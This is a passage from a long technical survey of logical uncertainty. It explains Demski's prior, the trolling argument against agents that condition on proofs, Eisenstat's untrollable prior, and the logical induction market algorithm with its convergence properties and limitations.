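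The process draws one sentence after another, keeping each one that is consistent with those kept so far and discarding the rest. P(A) is the probability that the process ever keeps A. Demski starts from pure logic, but an agent can start with the axioms of PA. The process is then Lindenbaum's construction with the sentences taken in random order. With probability 1 every sentence is eventually drawn, so the whole run produces a completion of PA, and the resulting P is coherent.

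No program can carry out the consistency checks, but Demski gives an approximation that works in rounds. To estimate P(A), round t does the following:

1. It starts with an empty list and draws random sentences, adding each to the list.
2. After each addition, it searches for a contradiction for an amount of time t. If it finds one, it removes the sentence it has just added.
3. It stops when it draws A or the negation of A, and records which one it drew.

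In the early rounds, many lists contain contradictions that the search is too short to find. Every contradiction has a finite proof, so undetected contradictions become rarer as t grows, while the chance of a consistent list does not shrink. The proportion of rounds that end with A therefore approaches P(A).

Demski hoped the prior would help formalise how people reason about mathematical conjectures, but it handles statistical evidence badly. *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* (Hahn, 2013) describes a problem that Paul Christiano raised. Let φ(1), φ(2), ..., φ(10¹⁰⁰) be logically unrelated sentences, and suppose the agent learns that exactly 90% of them are true. Without further information, it should give each one a probability of about 0.9.

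Demski's process instead treats each sentence as a fair coin flip until it has made the allowed number false. It reaches that number after about 2 × 10⁹⁹ sentences and must then make the remaining 8 × 10⁹⁹ true. Because short sentences tend to come up first, φ(n) gets a probability near 0.5 when n has a short description. The agent expects half of these sentences to be exceptions to the trend, five times the overall rate, only because they are easy to write down.

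This failure is unrelated to coherence. The prior meets a minimum standard of open-mindedness that Hahn proposes, giving a sentence of length ℓ a probability of at least about 1/2^ℓ unless coherence forces that probability to be 0. A later version of the prior draws whole theories at a time, by feeding random bits to a universal program that prints sentences. Solomonoff induction also uses programs, predicting a sequence by weighing all programs that could produce it and favouring short ones. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* sketches an argument, with an admitted gap, that the later prior does not share the strengths of Solomonoff induction on empirical problems.

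### Confidence in true Π1 sentences

Many people become more confident of Goldbach's conjecture as computers check more cases. A coherent agent cannot learn this way. PA proves each true case, so the agent already assigns it probability 1, and conditioning on it changes nothing. The agent's confidence can grow only in the estimates it makes while computing. The next question is whether those estimates could at least converge to 1 for every true Π1 sentence.

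Will Sawin and Abram Demski studied this question at a 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report*, they proved that if an agent converges to certainty about true Π1 sentences and has "some plausible coherence properties", then some short true Π2 sentences receive arbitrarily low probabilities in the limit.

The strength of those coherence properties matters, because no limit-computable P that is fully coherent over PA can satisfy the assumption about Π1 sentences. Suppose such a P gave probability 1 to every true Π1 sentence. A program with a halting oracle can compute P to any precision, so it can build a completion of PA by deciding sentences one at a time, keeping the joint probability of the accepted sentences positive. This completion contains every true Π1 sentence, because the negation of each has probability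 0 and is never accepted. By the Limit Lemma, the completion is limit-computable. But every limit-computable completion of PA contains a false belief that some program halts, and so lacks a true Π1 sentence, which is a contradiction.

If Sawin and Demski's theorem required full coherence over PA, it would therefore be true but empty. Its conclusion has force for agents that are less than fully coherent, and two weak conditions are already enough to produce low probabilities for true Π2 sentences:

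- The probability of "some number satisfies ψ" is at least the probability of ψ(n) for each n.
- The probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1.

Suppose an agent's estimates converge, its limiting probabilities meet these conditions, and every true Π1 sentence gets probability 1. Every true Σ2 sentence then also gets probability 1, because it follows from one of its instances, which is a true Π1 sentence. If every true Π2 sentence had a probability of at least 0.01, every false Σ2 sentence would have a probability of at most 0.99. A program with a halting oracle could then decide any Σ2 sentence by computing its probability closely enough to tell 1 from 0.99. This is impossible, because deciding all Σ2 sentences requires the answers to the second halting problem. So some true Π2 sentence has a probability below 0.01, and the same argument works for any other positive number.

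Agents that meet these conditions exist. One of them determines in the limit whether each Σ1 and Π1 sentence is true, and gives every other Σ2 sentence probability 1 and every other Π2 sentence probability 0. It gives probability 0 to "for every number there is a larger prime", which PA proves, so it is far from coherent over PA.

A fully coherent agent respects theorems like this one, but its errors begin one level lower and can be just as severe. The argument about oracle programs in the previous section used a formula V(x) and two disjoint sets, A and B, that no program with a halting oracle can separate. For each n in A, some true Π1 sentence implies V(n) in PA, and for each n in B, some true Π1 sentence implies the negation of V(n). Let P be coherent and limit-computable. If P assigned every true Π1 sentence a probability of at least 0.6, then it would assign V(n) at least 0.6 for n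 in A and at most 0.4 for n in B, and a program with a halting oracle could use P to separate the two sets. So some true Π1 sentence R has a probability below 0.6.

Suppose the agent learns R. If P(R) is positive, the updated probabilities are still coherent and limit-computable, so some other true Π1 sentence has a probability below 0.6 given R. The conjunction of the two is equivalent to a true Π1 sentence, and its original probability is below 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Repeating the argument gives a conjunction of ten such sentences with a probability below 0.01, unless the probability reaches 0 sooner. Every coherent, limit-computable P therefore gives arbitrarily low probabilities to some true Π1 sentences, even if it gives none of them probability 0, as with the infinite mixture.

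A completion drawn from such a P avoids false beliefs about halting only if it contains all these conjunctions, which has probability 0. If Demski's process starts from PA, then with probability 1 the theory it builds will include the claim that some program halts when it actually runs forever.

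## An agent that updates its probabilities on proofs

No program can compute probabilities that respect every theorem of PA, but a program can start without knowing most theorems and learn them one at a time as it finds proofs. The usual rule for learning is *conditioning*. When an agent learns B, its new probability for A is P(A | B), which is P(A and B) divided by P(B).

A coherent agent cannot learn mathematics by conditioning, because it already assigns probability 1 to every theorem. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives the example of the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π. PA proves which digit it is, so a coherent agent is certain of it without calculating it. *Bayesianism in Math* (2021) adds that new theorems cannot change the agent's probability for a conjecture that the axioms neither prove nor refute.

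The same problem arises in science. In 1915 Einstein supported his theory of gravity by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known about the anomaly for over half a century, so Einstein became more confident because he discovered that the theory implied it. A coherent agent would have known this as soon as it considered the theory. In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, Garber proposes treating "h implies e" as a sentence with no internal structure, like a report of a coin toss, and requiring coherence only for "and", "or" and "not". He proves that an agent can then be uncertain of almost every such implication and still respect the rule that A and "A implies B" together give B.

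### Learning an implication

An agent can treat arithmetic the same way, taking equations and sentences that begin with "every" or "some" as the basic units. P is *propositionally coherent* if it obeys the rules of probability for combinations of these units, whatever the units mean. A program can check such combinations with truth tables, so P can be computable. The simplest example gives each unit probability 1/2, independently of the others.

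Let A be Con(PA), and let B be "for every number there is a larger prime". The agent knows neither, and then it sees a proof of "if A, then B".

| Combination | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A and not B | 1/4 | 0 |
| not A and B | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| neither | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The probability of A falls from 1/2 to 1/3 because the proof rules out one of the two ways A could be true. The probability of B rises to 2/3. Mathematicians sometimes react similarly. For example, someone may doubt the axiom of choice after learning that it implies the Banach–Tarski theorem, that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each the same size as the original.

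Here, however, the implication is a theorem only because B is a theorem. If the agent had seen a proof of B itself, its probability for A would have stayed at 1/2. That probability would also return to 1/2 if the agent saw a proof of B later.

In general, learning "if A, then B" multiplies the odds of A, P(A)/P(not A), by P(B | A), because it rules out only the cases in which A is true and B is false. The odds therefore fall whenever the agent doubts B given A.

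### The trolling argument

In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski shows that a computable agent always has enough such doubts for others to exploit. A *troll* shows the agent only correct proofs but chooses which ones. The simplest version of the argument, due mainly to Scott Garrabrant, needs four assumptions:

- P is computable.
- P is propositionally coherent.
- P gives a positive probability to every sentence that PA does not refute. (Demski assumes this only for theorems, but the stronger form simplifies the argument.)
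- When the agent sees a proof of B, it conditions on B.

Let A be a sentence that PA leaves undecided. Demski's lemma is that some theorem B has P(B | A) ≤ 1/2. If every theorem had a probability above 1/2 given A, every refutable sentence would have one below 1/2, because its negation is a theorem. A program could then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences by comparing these probabilities with 1/2, but no program can separate them. If the program can only estimate P, the argument still gives a theorem with P(B | A) ≤ 0.6, which is enough.

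The troll searches for such a B and shows the agent a proof of "if A, then B". This at least halves the odds of A. The updated probabilities meet the same assumptions, so the troll can repeat the step with another theorem. After ten steps, the odds are at most 1/1024 of what they were. To raise the probability of A, the troll lowers the odds of "not A" in the same way.

For the agent with independent units, each new theorem changes the odds by exactly a factor of 2:

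| The agent sees proofs of | Odds of A | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 1 : 1 | 1/2 |
| "if A, then B" for three new theorems B | 1 : 8 | 1/9 |
| "if not A, then B" for six more | 8 : 1 | 8/9 |
| "if A, then B" for nine more | 1 : 64 | 1/65 |

*The Two-Update Problem, Part 2* describes a similar agent. If its probabilities converge, they converge to 0 or 1. For an undecided sentence, the order of the proofs can determine which of the two.

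The troll can also make an agent almost certain that a sentence is false shortly before a proof of it arrives, which is arguably worse than causing wild beliefs about sentences that no proof will ever settle. Demski worries less about malicious outsiders than about the agent's own theorem prover, which might happen to find proofs in a misleading order.

### Predicting the troll

People who draw conclusions from a sample usually consider how someone selected it. After Demski presented the result at MIRI, someone suggested that the agent should likewise model how the troll selects proofs. *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* sketches an argument that this fails if the agent still updates in the same way. The troll can go through all the theorems B₁, B₂, B₃, ... in any order and prove "if A, then Bₙ" for each, without searching for theorems that the agent doubts.

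After n steps, the odds of A are the original odds multiplied by P(B₁ and B₂ and ... and Bₙ | A). As n grows, this factor approaches the probability that all the theorems of PA are true, given A. If that probability were positive, a program that flips coins could use P to generate a completion of PA with positive probability, which Jockusch and Soare proved impossible. So the factor approaches 0, however well the agent predicts the troll's choices.

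The troll can also go through "if not A, then B₁", "if not A, then B₂" and so on. After n proofs about A and m about "not A", the odds of A are

P(A and B₁ and ... and Bₙ) : P(not A and B₁ and ... and Bₘ).

Both sides approach 0, and the troll controls how quickly each does, so it can make the ratio as low or as high as it likes, as often as it likes.

The essential assumption is that P is computable. If P were coherent, the two sides would stay at P(A) and P(not A) forever. A computable P gives probability 0 to the theorems of PA all being true together. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes such a prior as not containing "a single correct hypothesis". But computability causes this problem only because the agent conditions on the theorem itself and nothing else.

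A small change to the evidence does not stop a troll. In Demski's main version of the argument, the agent conditions on "PA proves B" and also accepts the principle "if PA proves B, then B". The logic of such statements, GLS, is decidable, so a computable P can respect it. A troll still succeeds with any undecided sentence for which the agent always leaves open both a proof and a refutation, and Demski shows that such sentences exist.

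### Garrabrant's obstacle

A similar argument applies even to agents that are not computable. Suppose a function P(A | T) gives the probability of A for any consistent theory T, including infinite ones. Garrabrant (2015) proves in *No Good Logical Conditional Probability* that no coherent function of this kind meets the seemingly reasonable condition that P(A | T) is 1 only if T proves A.

The proof starts with a sentence A that pure logic neither proves nor refutes, and builds a theory in steps. Each step takes a sentence r for which the theory so far proves neither "if A, then r" nor "if A, then not r". It adds whichever of the two has the conclusion that is less probable given A, so the odds of A at least halve. The resulting infinite theory T neither proves nor refutes A. Since "not A" implies every added sentence, Garrabrant assumes that adding more of them never lowers the probability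 of "not A". Given T, the probability of "not A" must then be 1, unless A had probability 1 at the start. In both cases, a sentence has probability 1 although the theory does not prove it.

The added sentences need not be theorems of PA, or even true. János Kramár replied that a good conditional probability may not need to handle theories that no program can list. Benya Fallenstein answered that, if the construction uses new symbols for the sentences r, the only obstacle to listing T is that P is uncomputable. Fallenstein still found the result worrying, because an agent should arguably be able to reason about computations larger than its own.

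### Eisenstat's prior

Sam Eisenstat found a computable prior that avoids trolling by changing what the agent conditions on. Demski presents it in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018). Let μ give each sentence a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1. As in Demski's prior, a process draws random sentences, here according to μ, and adds each one to a sequence unless it contradicts the sentences already there. P(A) is again the probability that A appears in the sequence. But this process checks for contradictions only with truth tables, so a program can run it.

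Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the sequence as a prediction of which sentences the agent will see proofs of, and in what order. If the third proof is a proof of B, the agent conditions on "the third sentence in the sequence is B" rather than just on B. It keeps the three proved sentences fixed and calculates what would happen if the random draws continued from there.

While A is still open, each new sentence drawn is A with probability at least μ(A). A program can therefore calculate how many draws make it almost certain that A or its negation appears, so it can compute P(A) to any precision. It also follows that P(A) stays between μ(A) and 1 − μ(not A) until the proofs settle A, whatever order they arrive in.

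For example, let A and "not A" each have weight 0.1. Let B₁ and its negation have weight 0.05 each, B₂ and its negation 0.025 each, and so on, and ignore all other sentences. The agent starts with P(A) = 1/2 and sees a proof of "if A, then B₁". The next relevant draw is:

- A, with probability 1/3;
- "not A", with probability 1/3;
- "not B₁", with probability 1/6, which rules out A;
- B₁, with probability 1/6, which leaves A with an even chance.

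P(A) is now 1/3 + 1/12 = 5/12, whereas conditioning on the truth of the implication would give 1/3. Suppose the troll then proves "if A, then Bₙ" for every n. A still appears if the process draws it before "not A" and before any of the sentences "not Bₙ". The sentences "not Bₙ" have a total weight of 0.1, so the probability of this is at least 0.1/0.3, and P(A) never falls below 1/3.

Eisenstat's P meets the first three assumptions above, so a troll could still manipulate an agent that used P but conditioned on the theorems themselves. Garrabrant's theorem does not apply either, because it assumes that adding r to a theory has the same effect as conditioning on r.

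### Why the order of proofs stops mattering

Eisenstat's agent also converges. Let A be a sentence that the proofs never settle. Choose a finite set of sentences large enough that the sentences outside it have a total weight below μ(A)/100. Until the process settles A, it is over a hundred times as likely to draw A next as to draw a sentence outside the set. So with probability above 99%, it settles A before it draws a sentence outside the set.

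A finite set of sentences has only finitely many combinations of truth values, so after some step the proofs have ruled out every combination they ever will. From then on, further proofs change P(A) by less than one percentage point. A larger finite set gives the same result for any smaller margin, so P(A) converges. The limit depends only on which sentences the agent eventually sees proofs of, not on the order of the proofs.

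If the agent eventually sees a proof of every theorem of PA, each theorem ends up with probability 1, and the limiting probabilities are coherent over PA. When a program supplies the proofs, these probabilities are also limit-computable. Like all coherent, limit-computable probabilities, they therefore give some true Π1 sentences arbitrarily low probabilities.

### What the prior does not learn

The bounds on P(A) are weak for most sentences. At most 100 sentences can have a weight of 0.01 or more, so for almost every sentence the bounds allow P(A) to swing between 1% and 99%. A reader made this objection to *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn explanation of the result. For a long sentence, the prior can prevent P(A) from oscillating forever but still allow large changes before P(A) settles.

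The agent also does not learn from patterns. Suppose that truth tables show no logical relation among φ(1), φ(2), φ(3), ..., and that μ gives each sentence the same weight as its negation. If the agent has seen proofs of 900 of the first 1,000 sentences and refutations of the other 100, it still gives the next one a probability of about 1/2. It assumes that all future proofs follow the same fixed weights, even if a troll has plainly been choosing the past ones, and this assumption also protects it from the troll.

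*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (Appel, 2018) tries to let the agent learn which regularities hold among its theorems. The process also draws random programs with a time limit, each of which accepts or rejects possible continuations of the sequence. It drops programs that run out of time, reject the sentences seen so far, or reject both a sentence and its negation as the next item. When the remaining programs disagree about a sentence, their weights determine the chance that it comes next, and the process drops the programs that disagree with the outcome. Appel hoped that rules that hold for the real theorems would come to dominate. But a correct rule can reach a point in the imagined sequence where it rejects both options, so the agent may expect the rule to stop holding eventually. Appel left this problem open.

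No such improvement lets a computable agent give positive prior probability to its theorem prover's complete output if the agent believes that the prover announces only truths. Suppose an agent did. The output includes every theorem of PA, and its probability would approach 1 as the agent saw more of it. Once that probability passed 0.6, the agent would give every theorem a probability above 0.6 and every refutable sentence a probability below 0.4. The agent could then be used to separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no algorithm can do. Eisenstat's prior gives the complete output probability 0 because it expects a proof or refutation of every sentence, including those that PA leaves open.

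Demski had already begun to doubt that an agent needs to condition on proofs. The argument for conditioning was that an agent should approve in advance of how it will respond to a proof. *Questioning GLS-Coherence* separates this from a weaker form of trust, in which the agent gives A probability p when it supposes that its later self will give A probability p. This trust does require conditioning if the agent can foresee exactly how it will respond to a proof. But an agent that will do long calculations after seeing the proof usually can't foresee its response. It can still trust its later beliefs, which leaves it free to respond to proofs by some other rule.

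## An agent that prices sentences as a market

An agent can treat its probabilities as prices. For each sentence A, it buys and sells shares that are worth $1 if A is true and nothing if A is false, so a share costs 70 cents when the agent's probability for A is 0.7. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used such bets to defend coherence. If an agent's prices are incoherent, a bookmaker can make a *Dutch book* against it, a set of bets on which the agent is certain to lose. No program can meet this standard for arithmetic, because anyone who knows a theorem that the agent prices below $1 can buy shares in it and be sure to profit.

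Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) relax the standard in *Logical Induction*. Their agent may lose money, but it must not let any betting strategy that a reasonably fast program can carry out win an unlimited amount at limited risk. They call this condition the *logical induction criterion* and give an algorithm that meets it. Because a program computes each day's prices, the prices are never coherent over PA on any day, but they converge to coherent limits.

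### Proofs, traders and plausible worlds

Each day, a program called the *deductive process* adds to a finite list of proved sentences. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. The agent then sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence. In the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues, only finitely many prices are nonzero on any given day.

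A *trader* is a program that buys and sells shares at these prices. It may sell shares it does not own, receiving the price immediately and owing $1 if the sentence is true. On day n it produces a strategy, which sets how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell as a function of all prices up to and including that day's. The strategy must be continuous, so a tiny change in prices can make only a tiny change in the number of shares traded. A trader is *efficient* if it can write its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

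Many sentences will never be proved or refuted, so a share's value needs a definition that does not depend on a payment. A *world* labels every sentence true or false and, like propositionally coherent probabilities, has to obey only truth tables. A world is *plausible* on day n if it makes every sentence on that day's list true. Truth tables do not cover "every" and "some", so the deductive process also has to list the logical axioms for them.

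On any day, a trader's cash and shares have a value in each plausible world. The trader *exploits* the market if these values, over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it.

Suppose the agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50 forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the sentence is proved on day 10, the trader's worst plausible loss before then is $4.50. From day 10 on, every share is worth $1 in all plausible worlds, and the trader gains 50 cents a day. This trader exploits the market, so the agent must not price the sentence this way.

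### A sentence and its negation at 0.6 each

Suppose that A and "not A" both cost 0.6. A trader sells one share of each.

| | If A is true | If A is false |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from the two sales | +$1.20 | +$1.20 |
| Owed on A | −$1.00 | 0 |
| Owed on "not A" | 0 | −$1.00 |
| Gain | +$0.20 | +$0.20 |

The trader gains 20 cents in every plausible world without knowing anything about A. This is true even if A is undecidable and so neither share ever pays out.

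Suppose exactly one of two sentences is true, and their prices are p and q. A trader can sell p + q − 1 shares of each sentence, or buy that many if the number is negative. This trade is continuous in the prices, unlike selling one share of each whenever the prices add up to more than $1 and buying one of each whenever they add up to less. At 0.6 and 0.6, the trader sells 0.2 shares of each and gains 0.2 × 0.2 = $0.04. Its gain is always (p + q − 1)², so it never loses money. If the agent meets the criterion, these squares must have a finite sum over all days. The two prices may therefore add up to 1.2 on a million days, but not on infinitely many, and their sum converges to 1.

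### Setting prices against one trader

The first part of the algorithm finds prices that defeat a single trader. The trader's strategy on a given day involves only finitely many sentences. If there are k of them, their possible prices form a k-dimensional cube. The algorithm's prices can be found using a rule that raises each sentence's price by the number of shares the trader would buy, or lowers it by the number the trader would sell, and then sets any price below 0 to 0 and any price above 1 to 1. This rule maps the cube to itself, and it is continuous because the strategy is. By *Brouwer's fixed-point theorem*, every such map leaves at least one point unchanged.

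At such a point, the rule changes no price. For each sentence, the trader therefore either does nothing, buys at $1 or sells at $0. A share is never worth more than $1 or less than $0, so the trader makes no profit in any world.

For the trader that compares A with "not A", the rule takes the prices p and q to 1 − q and 1 − p. Starting from 0.6 and 0.6, it gives 0.4 and 0.4, then 0.6 and 0.6 again, so repeating the rule never finds a fixed point. The fixed points are all the pairs that add up to 1, such as 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.9 and 0.1. The algorithm instead searches by brute force, trying one list of fractions after another until it reaches prices at which the trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in any world. Continuity guarantees that such fractions exist near a fixed point. The trader's total gain over all days is then less than $1.

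If a trader's strategy is not continuous, there may be no suitable price. For example, if a trader buys one share of A whenever the price is below 0.6 and sells one otherwise, then at every price it profits in some world. A trader that moves continuously from buying to selling does neither at some price in between.

Svozil (2026), in *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading*, uses a different method against a trader in ordinary assets, moving each price against the position the trader has just taken. For every computable trader whose orders are exact fractions, this gives a computable series of prices on which the trader never makes a profit. Svozil points out that no single series makes every trader lose, since a trader who always holds the asset and one who always bets against it cannot both lose when the price moves. A single series can still meet the logical induction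 criterion, which only rules out unlimited gains at limited risk.

### Defeating every efficient trader at once

The algorithm goes through all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit, which covers every efficient trader. If a program misses its limit or produces something other than a valid strategy, it does not trade that day.

The algorithm then combines the traders into one and sets prices against the combination. It gives each trader a budget so that one trader's losses can't keep hiding another's gains. Without budgets, if one trader gained $1 a day and another lost $1 a day, the two together would gain nothing, and the prices would not stop the first from profiting. If a trader has $3 left in some plausible world, and today's order could lose $6 there, the algorithm halves the whole order. If the trader's original orders would already have lost the entire budget in some plausible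 world, the trader stops for good. A program can check these limits, because only finitely many sentences matter on any day and truth tables cover all combinations of their truth values.

A trader that exploits the market has some limit on its losses, but the algorithm is not given that limit. It therefore runs copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. The copy of trader k with budget b enters the combination with weight 1/2^(k+b), and trader k starts on day k. Only n traders are active on day n, and a copy with a large enough budget places the same orders as the original, so a program can calculate the infinite sum exactly.

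Suppose some efficient trader exploited the market. Then one of its copies would too. The other copies together can lose at most $2, because the sum of b/2^(k+b) over all k and b is 2. The copy's gains would still be unlimited after multiplication by its small weight, so they would outweigh this loss and the combined trader would also exploit the market. But the algorithm sets each day's prices so that the combined trader gains less than $1 in total. So no efficient trader exploits the market.

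### Where the prices converge

The price of every sentence converges. Suppose the price of A fell below 0.4 infinitely often and rose above 0.6 infinitely often. A trader could buy a share below 0.4, sell it above 0.6 and repeat, gaining at least 20 cents each time. It would never own more than one share, so its risk would be limited. A continuous version starts buying at 0.45 and selling at 0.55, and trades more as the price moves further past those points. The same argument works for any other two prices. So a troll that uses a program to choose the order of the proofs can move the agent's probabilities, but cannot drive them up and down forever.

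The limiting prices are coherent over PA. Suppose A is a theorem but its price converges to 0.9. Once the proof arrives and the price settles near 0.9, a trader can buy one share every day. Each share is already worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader gains about 10 cents a day forever. The price of a theorem must therefore converge to 1. Similarly, the price of a refutable sentence must converge to 0, because otherwise a trader could profit by selling shares of it. If PA proves that A and B are not both true, a trader can profit from any lasting gap between the price of "A or B" and the sum of the prices of A and B, as in the trade with A and "not A".

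The estimates for Demski's prior and the beliefs of Eisenstat's agent also have coherent limits. If the only requirement is that the price of every theorem ends up at 1, an even simpler agent is enough. It prices every sentence at 0 and raises the price to 1 when it finds a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues think the main advantage of their agent is what it learns before proofs are available.

### Learning ahead of the proofs

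Suppose a very slow program g outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but PA can prove this only for one input at a time, by running g. Let Aₙ be the sentence "g outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n". Each Aₙ is a theorem, and an efficient program can write it down without running g. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of Aₙ on day n converges to 1, even if the deductive process needs far more than n days to prove Aₙ. They call this *provability induction*, and it holds for every sequence of theorems that an efficient program can write down.

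To see why, suppose that the price of Aₙ on day n is below 0.9 for infinitely many n. A trader buys a share of one such Aₙ and buys nothing more until the proof arrives. It gains at least 10 cents, then waits for the next low price. It never has more than 90 cents at risk, but makes a profit infinitely often. (An efficient trader may notice a proof only long after it appears, but the delay does not limit its total gain.)

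The choice of the nth sentence on the nth day is arbitrary. Taking every second sentence of an efficient sequence gives another efficient sequence, so the agent eventually learns to believe two new sentences a day. By the same reasoning, it eventually believes n² sentences by day n.

The agent also learns how sentences relate to each other. PA proves that exactly one of "g outputs 0", "g outputs 1" and "g outputs 2" is true for each input. For large n, the prices of the three sentences about input n therefore add up to nearly 1 on day n, even if the agent cannot tell which one is true.

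Unlike Eisenstat's prior, the agent also learns from frequencies. Suppose that 90% of the sentences in an efficient sequence are true, that PA decides each of them, and that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out infinitely many in which the frequency differs. Then the price of the nth sentence on day n converges to 0.9. If it were below 0.8 infinitely often, a trader could buy shares at those times for under 80 cents and receive 90 cents per share on average. For the same reason, the agent gives a probability of about 1/10 to the claim that a very late digit of π is 7, if no efficient method predicts such digits. Once the deductive process has worked out the digit, the price moves to 0 or 1.

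### Undecidable sentences

If PA neither proves nor disproves a sentence, the sentence's price converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property *non-dogmatism*.

Suppose PA does not refute A, but the price of A converges to 0. A trader buys one share when the price falls below 1/2, another when it falls below 1/4, another below 1/8 and so on. It spends less than $1 in total, while its number of shares grows without limit. On every day, A is true in some plausible world, where each share is worth $1. The trader therefore exploits the market, even if none of its shares ever pays. So if PA does not refute A, the limit of A's price is above 0. If PA does not prove A, the same argument applied to "not A" shows that the limit is below 1.

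The limit for an undecidable sentence A is at least C/2^K(A) away from both 0 and 1, where K(A) is roughly the Kolmogorov complexity of A and C is the same positive number for all sentences. This minimum distance is smaller for more complicated sentences.

The agent's limiting prices can give positive probability to infinitely many sentences all being true together. Suppose that the deductive process starts with pure logic instead of PA. The limiting price of the first n axioms of PA, joined by "and", then stays above the same positive number for every n. No computable prior can do this. If the agent conditions its prices on the first n axioms on day n, the conditional prices meet the criterion for PA.

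### Why a true Π1 sentence can stay in doubt

Let q be a program that never halts, although PA does not prove this. The Π1 sentence "q never halts" is true, but by non-dogmatism its price converges to a number below 1.

Suppose "q halts" costs 5 cents and a trader sells one share every day. The trader is right that q never halts, but PA never refutes "q halts". So on every day there is still a plausible world in which q halts and the trader owes $1 for each share. The trader's possible loss grows by 95 cents a day without limit, so the trader does not exploit the market, and nothing forces the price down to 0.

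The agent does learn not to expect q to halt soon. Let f be any computable function, such as f(n) = 2^(2ⁿ). PA refutes each sentence "q halts within f(n) steps", and an efficient program can write these sentences down without calculating f(n). By provability induction, the price of the nth sentence on day n converges to 0 as n grows. But the price of "q halts" may converge to 0.05. The limiting prices therefore violate Gaifman's condition, which requires the probability of "q halts" to be at most the limit of the probabilities of these finite claims.

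For some program that never halts, the agent even ends up more than 99% confident that it halts. This is because the agent's limiting probabilities are coherent and limit-computable, and all such probabilities are arbitrarily low for some true Π1 sentences.

### No computable waiting time

The limiting prices are coherent, so no program can compute or even approximate them. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that no program can calculate how long a theorem's price may take to rise.

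Suppose a program could take a sentence A and a number m and find a day after which the price of A stays above 1 − 1/m if A is a theorem. We could then decide whether any given sentence A is a theorem by running two searches side by side. One looks for a proof of A. The other looks for a number m and a later day than the program gives for m on which the price of A is at most 1 − 1/m.

- If A is a theorem, only the first search succeeds.
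- If A is not a theorem, its price converges to a number below 1, so the second search succeeds for some large m.

No such program exists, because no program can decide which sentences are theorems. This is a serious drawback for an agent that needs to know when to rely on its prices, but it affects every agent that meets the criterion.

The algorithm limits how often the agent can repeat a mistake. The combined trader gains less than $1 and the copies lose at most $2 in total, so if trader k never loses as much as b dollars, it wins at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars from day k on. The trader that compares A with "not A" never loses, so b can be 1. It gains 4 cents each day that both cost 0.6, so they can both cost 0.6 on at most 150 × 2^k days from day k on. Even if this trader were only the hundredth on the list, that would allow about 2 × 10³² days. The same method gives a computable limit on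 how often the price of A can swing between 0.4 and 0.6. As with a dialectical system, we can't tell from the maximum number of changes whether the last one has happened.

### Cost and early mistakes

The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It finds prices by brute-force search and checks them against all 2^m combinations of truth values for m sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues do not state a running time, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions.

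"Logical Induction" compares its agent to Solomonoff induction, which no program can carry out but which has influenced practical methods that combine many predictors. The paper's construction also works with weaker traders, such as those that run in linear time. The resulting agent would learn fewer patterns but could run faster. For a limited subject, the paper suggests using a small collection of fast traders and finding approximate prices by gradient descent, which improves a guess in small steps. It leaves open whether such an agent would learn logical patterns well in practice.

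Another objection is that the criterion does not restrict the prices on any particular day. An agent that meets it would still meet it if we changed all the prices on finitely many days, for example by pricing every sentence at 0 on day 23. The criterion alone therefore doesn't help an agent that has to act on day 23. The bound on each trader's winnings applies to the algorithm from the start, but it is too large to make the early prices trustworthy.

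It can also be hard to judge the prices by how the sentences turn out. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence of sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each block depends on a different, very late digit of π, and its sentences are all true if that digit is even and all false if it is odd. If no efficient method predicts these digits, the agent learns to price each sentence at about 0.5. Suppose the block of 1,000 is true and the next block of 10,000 is false. At least 90% of the sentences so far are true after the first of these blocks, and at most 11% after the second. The agent looks badly wrong both times, although 0.5 was a reasonable price throughout. The theorem on such cases guarantees only that the average error comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often.

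### Thinking about a chosen question

An agent of this kind cannot decide to investigate a particular conjecture. It considers more and more traders and sentences, whether or not they are relevant to the conjecture. In the discussion below Yuan's article, David Corfield, who has written on the philosophy of mathematics, objected that this leaves out what gives a mathematician a reasoned degree of belief in a conjecture, which he considered one of the most interesting parts of the subject. He had in mind analogies between different areas, such as Euler's treatment of (sin x)/x as if it were a polynomial, which later mathematics justified.

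Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote the paper, replied that the agent does learn from some analogies. Suppose efficient programs can write down two sequences of sentences, and corresponding sentences are usually both true or both false. The prices in one sequence will then come to follow those in the other, except where the agent has found a better way to predict the differences. More generally, if a fast program can imitate how mathematicians make good guesses, then some trader uses that program, and the agent's prices eventually become at least as accurate. Mike Shulman, another participant, doubted that many real analogies take the form of two matching lists. Benson-Tilsen's second argument does not need matching lists, but it assumes that a fast program can reproduce mathematical judgement.

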